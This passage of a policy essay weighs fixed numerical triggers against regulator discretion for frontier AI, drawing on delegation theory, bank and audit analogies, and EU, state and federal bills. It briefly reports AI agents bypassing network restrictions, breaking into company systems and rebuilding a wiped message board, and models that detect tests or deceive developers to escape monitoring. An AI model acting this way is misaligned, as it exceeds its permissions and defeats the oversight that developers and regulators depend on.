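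The regulator could still look for evidence like the banks' interest rates by examining what a developer does when it isn't trying to satisfy the regulator. For example, a developer might report that a model is little help with laboratory biology while its sales staff tell drug companies the opposite. Internal forecasts made before the safety report could also be revealing. The regulator could also ask a laboratory with no stake in the release to estimate the same risk, much as the researchers compared two banks' estimates for one borrower. None of these checks requires a catastrophe or a large number of models.

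Discretion over whom to inspect matters less when there are only a few developers, since a regulator could visit them all. Officials would still have to choose which tests to rerun and which training records to read. Judgment may help with those choices, but the Gujarat inspectors had past readings from plants that used familiar equipment, while a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier record would lead an inspector to check. If the regulator also chose some checks at random, it could learn whether the checks it picked itself found more problems than the random ones.

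The auditor reform is easier to apply to AI, because an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient even when the harm is rare. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while few organizations can test the most capable AI models. Assigning evaluators at random does little to prevent leniency if only two are competent and both hope to work for the developer later. The reform also relied on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. More truthful reports about AI models might change little if the law imposed no serious penalty for a bad result.

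Repeat readings are harder to adapt, because rerunning an AI test doesn't help if the model detects the test both times. In Gujarat, plants could similarly turn on their equipment for an auditor's scheduled visit, so it helped that the colleges came unannounced. A closer equivalent for AI would be to check a sample of the model's answers to ordinary users, with their privacy protected. That could reveal whether the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use, but only after release.

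A national AI regulator may also have the state bank examiners' problem. If a government expects domestic developers to bring jobs or an advantage over rival countries, its officials may hesitate to restrict them even if no company has offered anyone a favor. This would be hard to detect by comparing refusal rates. If two teams each reviewed 40 models and refused 5% and 10% of them, they would refuse two and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The regulator would learn more by having both teams judge the same 40 files without conferring, because any disagreement would then come from the reviewers.

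## Which failure is worse when the regulator depends on developers

The field studies measure the harm from gaming in some industries and from lenient officials in others, but none compares the two under the same law. Theory can fill part of the gap, because economists who study delegation have worked out how much freedom to give an expert who knows more than you and wants something slightly different.

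### How much freedom to give an expert

In Bengt Holmström's standard 1984 model, the person in charge can't pay the expert for good decisions and can only limit the expert's options. That suits AI, where rewarding an honest report might take millions of dollars. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates his assumptions and examines what happens when one of them changes.

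In the AI case, the decision is how much freedom a developer gets in releasing a model. The right amount, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An official can see t, which the legislature can't, but favors the developer and would choose t + b, where b is the size of that bias. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the decision and t, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

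If the legislature fixes a single decision in advance, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If it lets the official choose freely, every decision is too lenient by b and the loss is b². With b = 0.2, that is 0.04, about half the loss from the fixed decision. The legislature can lower the loss further, to 0.029, by letting the official choose anything up to a cap of 1 − b, which is 0.8 here. The cap rules out the most lenient decisions. It falls as b grows, and at b = 0.5 the official always chooses the cap, so the result is the same as fixing the decision at 0.5.

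Closer aims therefore justify more freedom, and so does greater uncertainty. If the right answer could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, discretion would be worth having up to a bias of 1 rather than 0.5. Neither the cap nor the effect of uncertainty holds in every case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find in *Optimal delegation* that a continuous range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Anesi and Seidmann give an example in which more uncertainty makes delegation less valuable.

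Anesi and Seidmann also prove that, for any middling bias, the legislature would do better with some amateur who can't tell certain cases apart than with a full expert. Take an official with a bias of 0.2 who knows only whether the right answer is in the lower or the upper half of the scale. The legislature offers her two options, 0.25 and 0.75. In the lower half, the right answer averages 0.25 and she would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so she picks 0.25. The average loss is 0.021, compared with 0.029 for the full expert under the best cap. An expert with the same two options would pick 0.75 whenever the right answer was above 0.3, because she could see exactly when leaning toward the developer suited her. With a bias of only 0.1, the expert would be the better choice.

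Removing the regulator's middle options can also help. American judges tell juries to convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, because jurors who want to reach some verdict might otherwise settle on manslaughter when the evidence of murder is unclear. An official who doesn't want to refuse a developer can compromise in a similar way by approving the release with a few conditions.

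The legislature could instead ask the official for advice and make the decision itself. An official who expects the legislature to correct for her bias will give vaguer or slanted advice, so the legislature won't learn everything she knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) finds that handing over the decision is better as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to the uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes matters worse unless the conflict is extreme, so a minister's power to overrule the regulator may do more harm than it appears to.

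### A rule and a regulator compared

In Holmström's model, the official knows the right answer and nobody games the fixed decision. Neither assumption holds for AI, but a simple comparison with invented numbers can allow for both problems.

A fixed rule treats different models alike. Let V be the loss from ignoring the differences between them and G the extra loss from gaming. A regulator can take some of those differences into account. Let r be the loss from what the regulator still doesn't know, and let b be its bias toward developers, which adds a loss of b², as before.

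loss under a fixed rule = V + G

loss under discretion = r + b²

| | Fixed rule | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator (V = 1, G = 0.3, r = 0.3, b = 0.5) | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| Dependent regulator (r = 0.7, b = 0.9) | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| Dependent regulator, and developers helped write the test (G = 0.6) | 1.60 | 1.51 |

The independent regulator does much better than the rule. A regulator that relies on developers knows less and favors them more, so the loss under discretion nearly triples and the rule does better. But in the middle row, dependence is assumed to affect only the regulator. If officials also needed developers' help to choose the virology test, developers would know better than anyone which questions they could train a model to fail. If that doubles the loss from gaming, discretion is again slightly better than the rule.

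A government without the expertise to judge a model probably can't choose a sound test for a fixed rule either, so a regulator's dependence on developers is, by itself, a poor argument for fixed rules. Critics of discretion tend to overlook this when they compare a captured regulator with a rule that somebody independent wrote.

Because the bias is squared, it matters most when it is large. Halving the dependent regulator's bias would save 0.61, while halving its ignorance would save 0.35. A government that can make only one reform to a badly dependent regulator should probably target the source of its bias toward developers, such as funding they can withdraw.

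Part of r would remain even if developers told the regulator everything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator that had read every report inside the company in June would probably have missed that significance too.

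### Influencing the rule or the decisions

Developers can also push the rule itself away from where the public interest would put it. If they shift the threshold by c, the loss under the rule rises by c², just as the regulator's bias adds b². The rule is then better only if

b² − c² > (V − r) + G

The left side is how much less biased the rule is than the regulator. The right side is the value of the knowledge that the rule ignores, plus the loss from gaming. With the dependent regulator in the middle row of the table, the right side is 0.6, so c has to stay below about 0.46. If developers can move the threshold half as far as they can move the regulator, the rule has almost no advantage. If they can move both equally far, the rule always does worse, because it ignores more knowledge and developers can game it.

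There are reasons to expect c to be smaller than b. Legislators write a threshold once, mostly in public, and opponents can read the draft. Developers don't yet know which of their future models it will cover. A lax threshold also helps every developer, so each would prefer that someone else pay for the lobbying. If five developers would each gain $30 million from a lax threshold but the campaign for it costs $50 million, none of them would pay for it alone. By contrast, a developer that would gain $500 million from an approval has plenty of reason to try to influence the official.

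But five companies can easily share the cost of a campaign that brings them $150 million, and outsiders can't always follow a public process. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who found that firms can take control of rulemaking by submitting more technical material than anyone else can digest.

A bad rule can also last for decades. *The Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture* (Kay, 2018) describes how American airline regulation grew out of a concern for safety. Officials reasoned that airlines needed enough money to maintain their planes, and the airlines argued that they would have to skimp on safety unless the government protected them from ruinous competition. Regulators came to limit new routes and control fares. By the 1950s there were rules defining a sandwich, in case an airline tried to compete by serving better food. Congress didn't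 abolish the system until the late 1970s, and publicity did little to stop it. The case isn't purely one of captured rules, because the agency also had discretion over fares and routes.

Influence over individual decisions is harder to see. It also has to be renewed, because a new official or a scandal can end it, but it can build up. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general in 1893, told a former client that the older a railroad commission became, the more it would take the railroads' view. He advised the industry "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

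Frequent revision makes writing fixed triggers look a lot like deciding individual cases. If a standards body updates its tests every quarter, developers get four chances a year to influence them, in technical meetings that few outsiders attend.

### Deciding while everyone is calm

Fixed triggers help even when officials are honest and well informed, because the threshold is set before the pressure to ignore it begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. The exchange chose that level in calm conditions, so nobody has to choose it in a panic. A regulator facing a finished model, impatient investors and a foreign rival about to launch will find it hard to refuse.

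A crude trigger can also be more accurate than a sophisticated one. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England tested which measures would have predicted bank failures in the financial crisis, using banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Kwak reports that risk-adjusted capital ratios did not predict failure, while the plain ratio of capital to total assets did. Among smaller banks, where Haldane had a large sample, complex measures did better, but simple ones did better again when he used only part of the sample. Complex measures need a lot of data to get right, and there are few banks with assets over $100 billion and even fewer leading AI developers.

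The best objection is that many of these banks faced no legal limit on the plain ratio before the crisis, so they had little reason to distort it. A measure that predicts well before regulators use it may stop doing so once they do. Gai, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation*, also warn that simple capital rules can discourage banks from holding safer assets. The usual response is to add detail, but they find that complex rules encourage gaming, give a false impression of control, and fit past crises too closely to cope with new ones. Banks may even prefer complexity because it preserves their advantage in knowledge.

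Defenders of fixed triggers can reply that a trigger only has to catch extreme cases. This is a fair reply if false alarms do little harm, as on an exchange, which can reopen soon after a halt. Barring a model is far more disruptive, and developers will press legislators to set the limit so high that it almost never applies. Share prices also come from a market that everyone can watch, whereas under version A of the running example the developer produces the score.

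### Dangers that nobody listed

The main argument for judgment is that fixed triggers can miss developments nobody foresaw. After OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. A trigger based on virology scores would not have covered that behavior, but an official with a general power to stop unsafe systems could have acted once she heard of it. Dean Ball gives an earlier example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Many thresholds designed before companies began training models to reason at length would have missed the first such models, even though those models were plainly at the frontier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines British policy, also concludes that a frontier AI regulator needs the flexibility to adapt its rules as the technology changes.

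However, the freedom to respond to new dangers also lets an official overlook them, and a regulator that depends on developers will hear about most new dangers from the company that caused them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests a partial answer, which is to keep Britain's AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise and give the power to regulate to an independent body. The institute could then work closely with companies without having to rule on their products. In the comparison, the regulator would get a lower r without a higher b.

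That would probably help, but Dessein's result suggests a limit. If the institute's staff come to share the developers' outlook, their advice will pass that bias on to the regulator. If the regulator discounts the advice for that reason, it loses some of the knowledge it wanted.

### Leaving the standards to private bodies

Mueller and Yoo favor voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups agree on, as they did for much of the internet. They prefer this to having legislators or officials decide what safety requires. People who work with the technology would write the standards, and rival standards could compete. Wi-Fi, for instance, beat Bluetooth as a way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. The US government's Clipper Chip, a design for encrypted communication that let the police listen in, had serious flaws, and few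 people used it. Mueller and Yoo consider private standards imperfect but better than the existing alternatives.

The main objection is that developers would choose which standards to follow and might choose weak ones. Mueller and Yoo answer that companies have reasons to accept strict standards, including lawsuits, public anger and the fear that the government will step in if they don't. They add that industry also captures public regulators, and that AI companies have conflicting interests and won't all push for the same thing.

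These are good points about most uses of AI, but weaker ones about catastrophic risk. Customers notice a slow connection, but they gain nothing directly when a chatbot refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. The threat of government action also works only if the government can act competently, and a government that depends on developers lacks that ability.

Ball proposes a version with more government involvement, in which public authorities would license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but it removes one of the pressures on which Mueller and Yoo rely, so safety would depend more on the certifiers and on the officials who license them. If those officials also depend on developers, they face the same risk of capture.

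### Finding a mistake and undoing it

Gaming is usually easier to detect than capture. An agency can write new questions and compare the results with the official score, and a large gap suggests that the developer trained the model for the test. Detecting capture requires knowing what an impartial regulator would have decided. But undetected gaming also does harm, because the developer can point to a passing score. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly specified requirement can give weak standards "false legitimacy".

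Neither approach works on a model the regulator has never heard of. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently find out which AI systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. A limit on release never applies to an undisclosed internal model, and no official reviews it.

Capture can be corrected faster than a gamed rule once somebody notices it, but it may take longer to notice. Suppose outsiders discover gaming after 3 months and the legislature takes another 18 to amend the law, while a regulator's leniency goes unnoticed for 3 years and a new director then ends it in a month. If developers release 40 models a year, about 70 get through under the gamed rule and 123 under the lenient regulator. If the legislature were slow enough, or the press noticed the leniency soon enough, more models would get through under the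 gamed rule. Neither correction recalls models that people have already downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such irreversible decisions exists only if someone can intervene beforehand.

Rapid technical change weakens the case for a fixed rule. If the right threshold moves by 0.5 a year on the scale of the comparison, an unrevised rule is off by 0.5 after one year and by 1 after two, which adds 0.25 and then 1 to its loss. The rule that beat the dependent regulator, with a loss of 1.30 against 1.51, would give up its lead in about 11 months. This assumes that the regulator keeps up with the change, which a badly staffed one may not.

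The effect of the number of firms is less clear. With only a few developers, officials deal with the same people in case after case, and outsiders see too few decisions to detect a pattern of favoritism. But a small group of companies can also coordinate more easily to influence a rule, and a regulator has time to examine each of their models closely. With hundreds of developers, case-by-case review would be slow and shallow, and a rule would look better.

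A flawed rule gives every developer the same wrong answer. Whether that is worse than separate mistakes depends on the harm. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same hidden danger. A fixed test has a 10% chance of missing it, in which case all five models pass. Five independent reviews, each with a 10% chance of error, would let the same number through on average, but the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The uniform rule is therefore safer if a single release is enough for a catastrophe, while independent reviews are safer if society can cope with one dangerous model but not with five at once. But reviews aren't really independent when one agency conducts them all using the same evidence from the same companies, and its mistakes may spread as widely as a bad rule's.

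### If one mistake could be a catastrophe

So far the comparison has counted excessive strictness as heavily as excessive leniency, which is wrong when leniency can end in a disaster. In another invented example, one model in 100 is dangerous. A fixed rule lets through 30% of dangerous models and blocks 20% of safe ones. A regulator lets through 50% of dangerous models but blocks only 5% of safe ones. Each safe model blocked costs $0.5 billion.

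For every 100 models, discretion saves about $7.4 billion compared with the rule by blocking fewer safe ones, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Discretion is therefore better only if a catastrophe would cost less than about $37 billion. A severe pandemic would cost far more than that, so for the worst risks the choice depends almost entirely on how often each approach lets a dangerous model through.

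High stakes don't automatically favor the rule. If gaming raised the rule's failure rate from 30% to 50%, it would stop no more of the dangerous models than the regulator and would still block more safe ones, so it would be worse however large the catastrophe. Legislators who choose a fixed trigger because the stakes are high need some evidence that it catches dangerous models even when developers are trying to game it.

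Banking offers less guidance here than elsewhere. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which borrows heavily from bank regulation, accepts that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply emergency money when safeguards fail, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a harmful AI system that has already spread. AI regulation therefore has to rely more on safeguards that apply beforehand, including a power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that such a power is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

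### A regulator with political aims

An official can also treat a developer harshly, or favor one developer over another, because politicians want it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls this the inverse of capture. A government could use safety reports to monitor what companies can build, pressure them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish a company that has fallen out of favor.

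The bias term covers this too, because b² is the same whether b is positive or negative. If one administration is too lenient by 0.9 and the next too strict by 0.9, the average bias is zero, but the public loses 0.81 under each. Developers also can't plan around a policy that reverses after an election. Something similar has happened in American finance, where officials in 2023 tightened the framework for designating firms as important to the whole financial system and in 2026 proposed to undo part of the change.

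Some professions and industries, like some politicians, might want an AI regulator to be too strict. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby it for restrictions that protect their work from competition. He argues that a legislature should settle these conflicts openly and that a central regulator would give every lobby a single place to apply pressure.

Washington's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act against one company. Anthropic's complaint that the controls went too far doesn't establish a political motive, but a regulator with broad discretion could easily give a safety reason for a political decision. A fixed trigger makes that harder, because a limit of 44% applies to the government's friends as well as its critics. Politicians could still write a threshold that catches only one company, or enforce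 it selectively, but outsiders would have a definite rule to compare their conduct with.

Some defenses against capture make political misuse easier. Giving ministers more control over a regulator may stop it from drifting toward industry, but it also puts the regulator's powers at their disposal. The remedies in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* partly avoid this problem. They include legal limits on what the government may do with safety reports, court review, and expiry dates after which the regulator's powers lapse unless the legislature renews them.

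### When each failure is worse

Gaming is the worse failure when:

- developers wrote the test or can practice on it, so they can pass without making the model safer;
- the technology changes faster than the legislature can revise the trigger;
- models differ in ways that matter and the regulator can investigate those differences without the developers' consent;
- outsiders can see the regulator's reasons and challenge an approval as well as a refusal.

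Capture, or political misuse of the same powers, is worse when:

- officials know little beyond what the trigger already measures, so discretion adds bias without adding much knowledge;
- people independent of the developers chose the trigger, and developers can't cheaply change what it measures;
- an approval is worth a great deal to one company and nobody outside the agency can check it;
- the trigger stops more dangerous models than officials do, and missing one would cost far more than blocking many safe ones;
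- ministers can direct individual decisions and courts can't review them.

If developers supply both the test and the regulator's evidence, the better choice depends on which the government can make independent sooner. Hiring a few outside scientists to write a secret test may take months, while building an agency that can judge a frontier model for itself may take years. But the test will soon need replacing, and the government will then need those scientists again.

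## Laws that combine triggers with judgment

A government that can't make either its test or its regulator fully independent can still use each to limit the other. AI laws already do this, but they differ in whether a numerical threshold or an official's judgment applies first, and in who can override the result.

### A presumption that both sides can challenge

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties stay in place.

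The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. The Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many people use it. One item contains another fixed trigger, a presumption that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it. This trigger is hard to game because a developer can't stay below 10,000 business customers without giving up sales, whereas it can sometimes cut its count of operations without hurting its product.

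Above the threshold, the developer has to supply the evidence, which makes sense because it knows the model best. But it can still choose what to send, for example by repeating a test until it gets a favorable result and reporting only that one. Below the threshold, the Commission has to discover that a powerful model exists and collect enough evidence to justify designating it. The power to designate therefore deters gaming only if the Commission has people looking for such models.

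The Commission can raise or lower the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make a change. The European procedure is better suited to a threshold that becomes outdated as training gets cheaper, but it also leaves developers with fewer officials to persuade.

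The Commission's most prominent use of its new powers has little to do with the threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks, and that these investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year.

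These cases require judgment about whether the companies assessed their risks properly and whether the Act applies at all, since it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers such failures. If the experts are right, a developer could temporarily avoid the duties by keeping a dangerous model in testing, no matter how many operations were used to train it.

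### Safety plans that developers write themselves

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this approach. Fixed amounts of compute and revenue determine whom the California law covers. The deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident are also fixed, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The developer decides almost everything else, including which tests to run and what level of risk is too high.

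Developers have little to gain from capturing officials under this design, since officials don't approve models. The design also adapts easily, because a developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. But developers can game the law by writing vague promises, which are harder to break. Suppose one developer commits in its framework not to release any model that scores above 44% on the virology test, while a rival promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both release a model that scores 47%, only the first has broken its promise.

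In California, a developer can also change its promise, such as by raising its limit from 44% to 50%, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would at least see the change and could ask why it came just before a release. If the developer breaks its promise instead, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a release worth $500 million.

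According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, among other things. If officials insisted on specific commitments, developers would find it harder to hide behind vague ones, but officials would then be judging the frameworks, which would give developers more reason to influence those officials.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may fall outside the definition, which would help explain why California's law did not cover the first such hacks.

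Many campaigners think developers shouldn't write the standards at all. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. This would stop developers from choosing easy promises, but it would also require officials who can write good standards. The state laws rely on developers partly because such officials are scarce.

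### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
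| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Outside assessment, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards that models must meet |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies most on private judgment. Under its July text, which Trahan has since revised, a developer must hire a verifier if it meets two fixed thresholds over three years: taking in more than $5 billion and spending at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier judges whether the developer's safety measures ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each verifier proposes its own tests, and the regulator must find those tests adequate before licensing the verifier.

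Some of these provisions would make verifiers less dependent on developers. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the developer still chooses its verifier. The July text also requires a yearly audit and bars developers from tying the auditor's pay to the result. That pay rule wouldn't have fixed the audits in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to be lenient because they wanted the factory to hire them again.

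The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold above 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. The regulator must review the threshold at least every two years, taking more efficient algorithms into account, and publish its reasons. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so the regulator would have to study the main problem but could not fix it. Developers could lobby the regulator to exempt their models by raising the threshold, but members of the public who wanted more models covered would have to go back to Congress.

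The July text has stricter incident rules than the state laws. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and the developer must report it within 72 hours. Policy Gradients reports that officials could also suspend a model's development or deployment.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that such verifiers can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place won't work and that competing verifiers will. Competition helps if verifiers compete to find dangers, but they could also compete to please the few companies that hire them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent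 than building a private industry from scratch.

MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would forbid developers from releasing models without approval. A developer would then gain nothing if officials failed to respond, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of a strict default. But the developer would gain a great deal from approval, and officials with few staff may approve models they haven't had time to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology gave a similar warning about an earlier proposal, saying that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models.

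SAFE AI, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, gives the government the largest role. Officials would test models before internal use and before release, covering the internal systems that most laws miss. They could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and due process for developers. Evaluators who work inside a company will see more than outsiders, but cultural capture starts with that kind of daily contact with staff. Rotating evaluators between companies would help reduce this risk.

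Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Until then, the government would have broad discretion and few standards to limit it. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The bills also differ in what a court could review. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, so a developer could challenge a refusal under any of the bills. Leniency is harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's choice not to act against someone. If officials never use a power to block models, outsiders will probably have no decision to take to court. MONITOR would produce a formal approval that they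 could challenge, though they would still have to show that it harmed them.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. This is a critic's reading, but it shows why a threshold should be judged together with the powers attached to it. The lower compute threshold Anthropic wants would cover more models, but that would do little if officials couldn't stop the release of any of them.

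### A trigger that starts a review

Version A bars a model that scores above 44%. A legislature could instead have that score trigger a review, much as Hassabis proposes for his standards body.

This reduces the reward for gaming. Suppose barring a model costs its developer $500 million. Under version A, the developer would spend up to that amount to stay below the limit. If crossing the limit leads only to a review that costs $20 million in delay, and officials refuse one in five reviewed models, crossing costs $120 million on average. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous might expect a 70% chance of refusal, which raises the cost to $370 million. Developers that know their models are dangerous would therefore still have the most reason to game the test.

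False alarms also do less harm, so legislators can set the trigger lower. The developer has to lose 3 points to get from 47% to 44%, but 12 points if the review starts at 35%. In the cost model used earlier for gaming, cost rises with the square of the points lost, so avoiding the lower trigger costs 16 times as much.

A review trigger also helps a small agency decide where to spend its time. In the earlier example of 30 testers and 40 models, each model gets 165 person-days. If a quick test clears 30 of the models at 20 person-days each, the other 10 get 600 person-days each. The quick test could clear models that need a full review, so the agency should fully review a few of the cleared ones at random.

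The weakness of this design is that the trigger guarantees only a review, and the official who conducts it can be captured or mistaken.

### Powers that only tighten, and exceptions that need reasons

A legislature can limit that official by letting her be stricter than the trigger but never more lenient. An AI model above 44% would stay off the market whatever she thought of it, and she could also refuse one below 44%. The developer would gain nothing by influencing her about a model above the trigger, though it would still want her to overlook problems with one below it. This limit works like the cap in Holmström's model.

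In the earlier example of 100 models, one of them dangerous, the rule had a 30% chance of missing the dangerous model and blocked 20% of the safe ones, while the regulator had a 50% chance of missing it and blocked 5%. If either can stop a release and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of missing the dangerous model falls to 15%, but they block 24% of the safe ones. At $0.5 billion for each safe model blocked, adding the regulator to the rule costs about $2 billion per 100 models and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 15 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about $13 billion.

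The gain depends on the rule and the official making different mistakes. If the official relies on the same test as the rule, she may miss every dangerous model that the rule misses, in which case the figure stays at 30%. She adds the most when she examines what the test doesn't measure, such as how the model behaves when it has tools and several days to work.

If regulators can only tighten the rules, they can't exempt harmless models above the limit, and a government could use the power to punish a company. Developers therefore need a quick way to appeal to a court. A legislature can also allow exceptions if officials publish their reasons. Officials can then correct a trigger when they honestly think it gives the wrong result, but anyone who wants to favor a developer has to do it in public.

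Published reasons are a weaker check when the subject is technical. An official who doesn't understand the developer's argument can copy it into her decision, which is soft capture. She may also have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. The July text of FRONTIER addresses a similar problem in developers' reports by requiring a developer that removes sensitive passages to publish a justification and give the regulator the full text. Officials who grant an exception could likewise send their full reasons to a second agency and publish a summary. Exceptions should also expire, so that officials have to defend them again when they know more.

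### Dividing the power between two agencies

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999), extends the earlier theory of capture to two regulators. The firm has two pieces of private information, and each regulator can learn one. A single regulator who learned both would know exactly what his silence was worth to the firm. With two regulators, neither knows what the other has found, so each is unsure how much to ask for, and some secret deals with the firm fail. The legislature can then keep both honest with smaller rewards. If regulators were certain to be honest, dividing the work between them would not have this benefit.

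A simpler version, with invented numbers, applies to an AI release. Two agencies each have an even chance of finding proof that a model is dangerous, either can block its release, and the release is worth $500 million to the developer. If one agency did all the work and found proof, the developer might pay up to $500 million for its silence. With two, the other agency may find proof anyway, so the first agency's silence is worth only $250 million.

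That protection disappears if both agencies read the same file from the developer, because the second will then usually miss whatever the first missed, and silence is again worth nearly $500 million. The second agency therefore needs its own tests and access to the model, which is expensive when few people can do the work. Each agency can also assume the other is checking, or the two can impose conflicting demands on a developer.

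The federal bills would divide some authority between federal and state governments by leaving stronger state laws in place. A developer that won over the Commerce Department would still have to meet California's requirements. The original FRONTIER bill would have removed part of this protection by overriding new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients explains.

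### A trigger added because bank supervisors were too lenient

American bank law combines most of these devices and has been in force for more than thirty years. In the 1980s, supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many took bigger risks and lost more, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that supervisors must take as a bank's capital falls. Banks had to meet some limits that adjusted for risk and others based on capital as a share of total assets. The original limits of the second kind were as follows:

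| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to raise capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Supervisor must take stronger steps, such as requiring new capital or a merger |
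| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, with limited exceptions |

Exceptions for banks in the lowest category need written reasons and the agreement of two agencies, the bank's supervisor and the FDIC, which covers insured deposits if the bank fails. Supervisors can treat an unsafe bank as if it were one category lower, but they can't move a weak bank up. When a failure costs the insurance fund a large amount, an inspector general must investigate how the supervisor handled the bank.

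Early evidence was encouraging. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital after the law without taking on more risk to compensate. But banks did well in the 1990s, which made capital easier to raise.

In *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?* (1997), Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren tested the triggers against an earlier wave of bank failures in New England. They concluded that the law would have made little difference, because supervisors had usually recognized that the banks were in trouble before their capital fell below the limits. Reported capital falls late because it depends on how soon a bank admits that its loans have gone bad.

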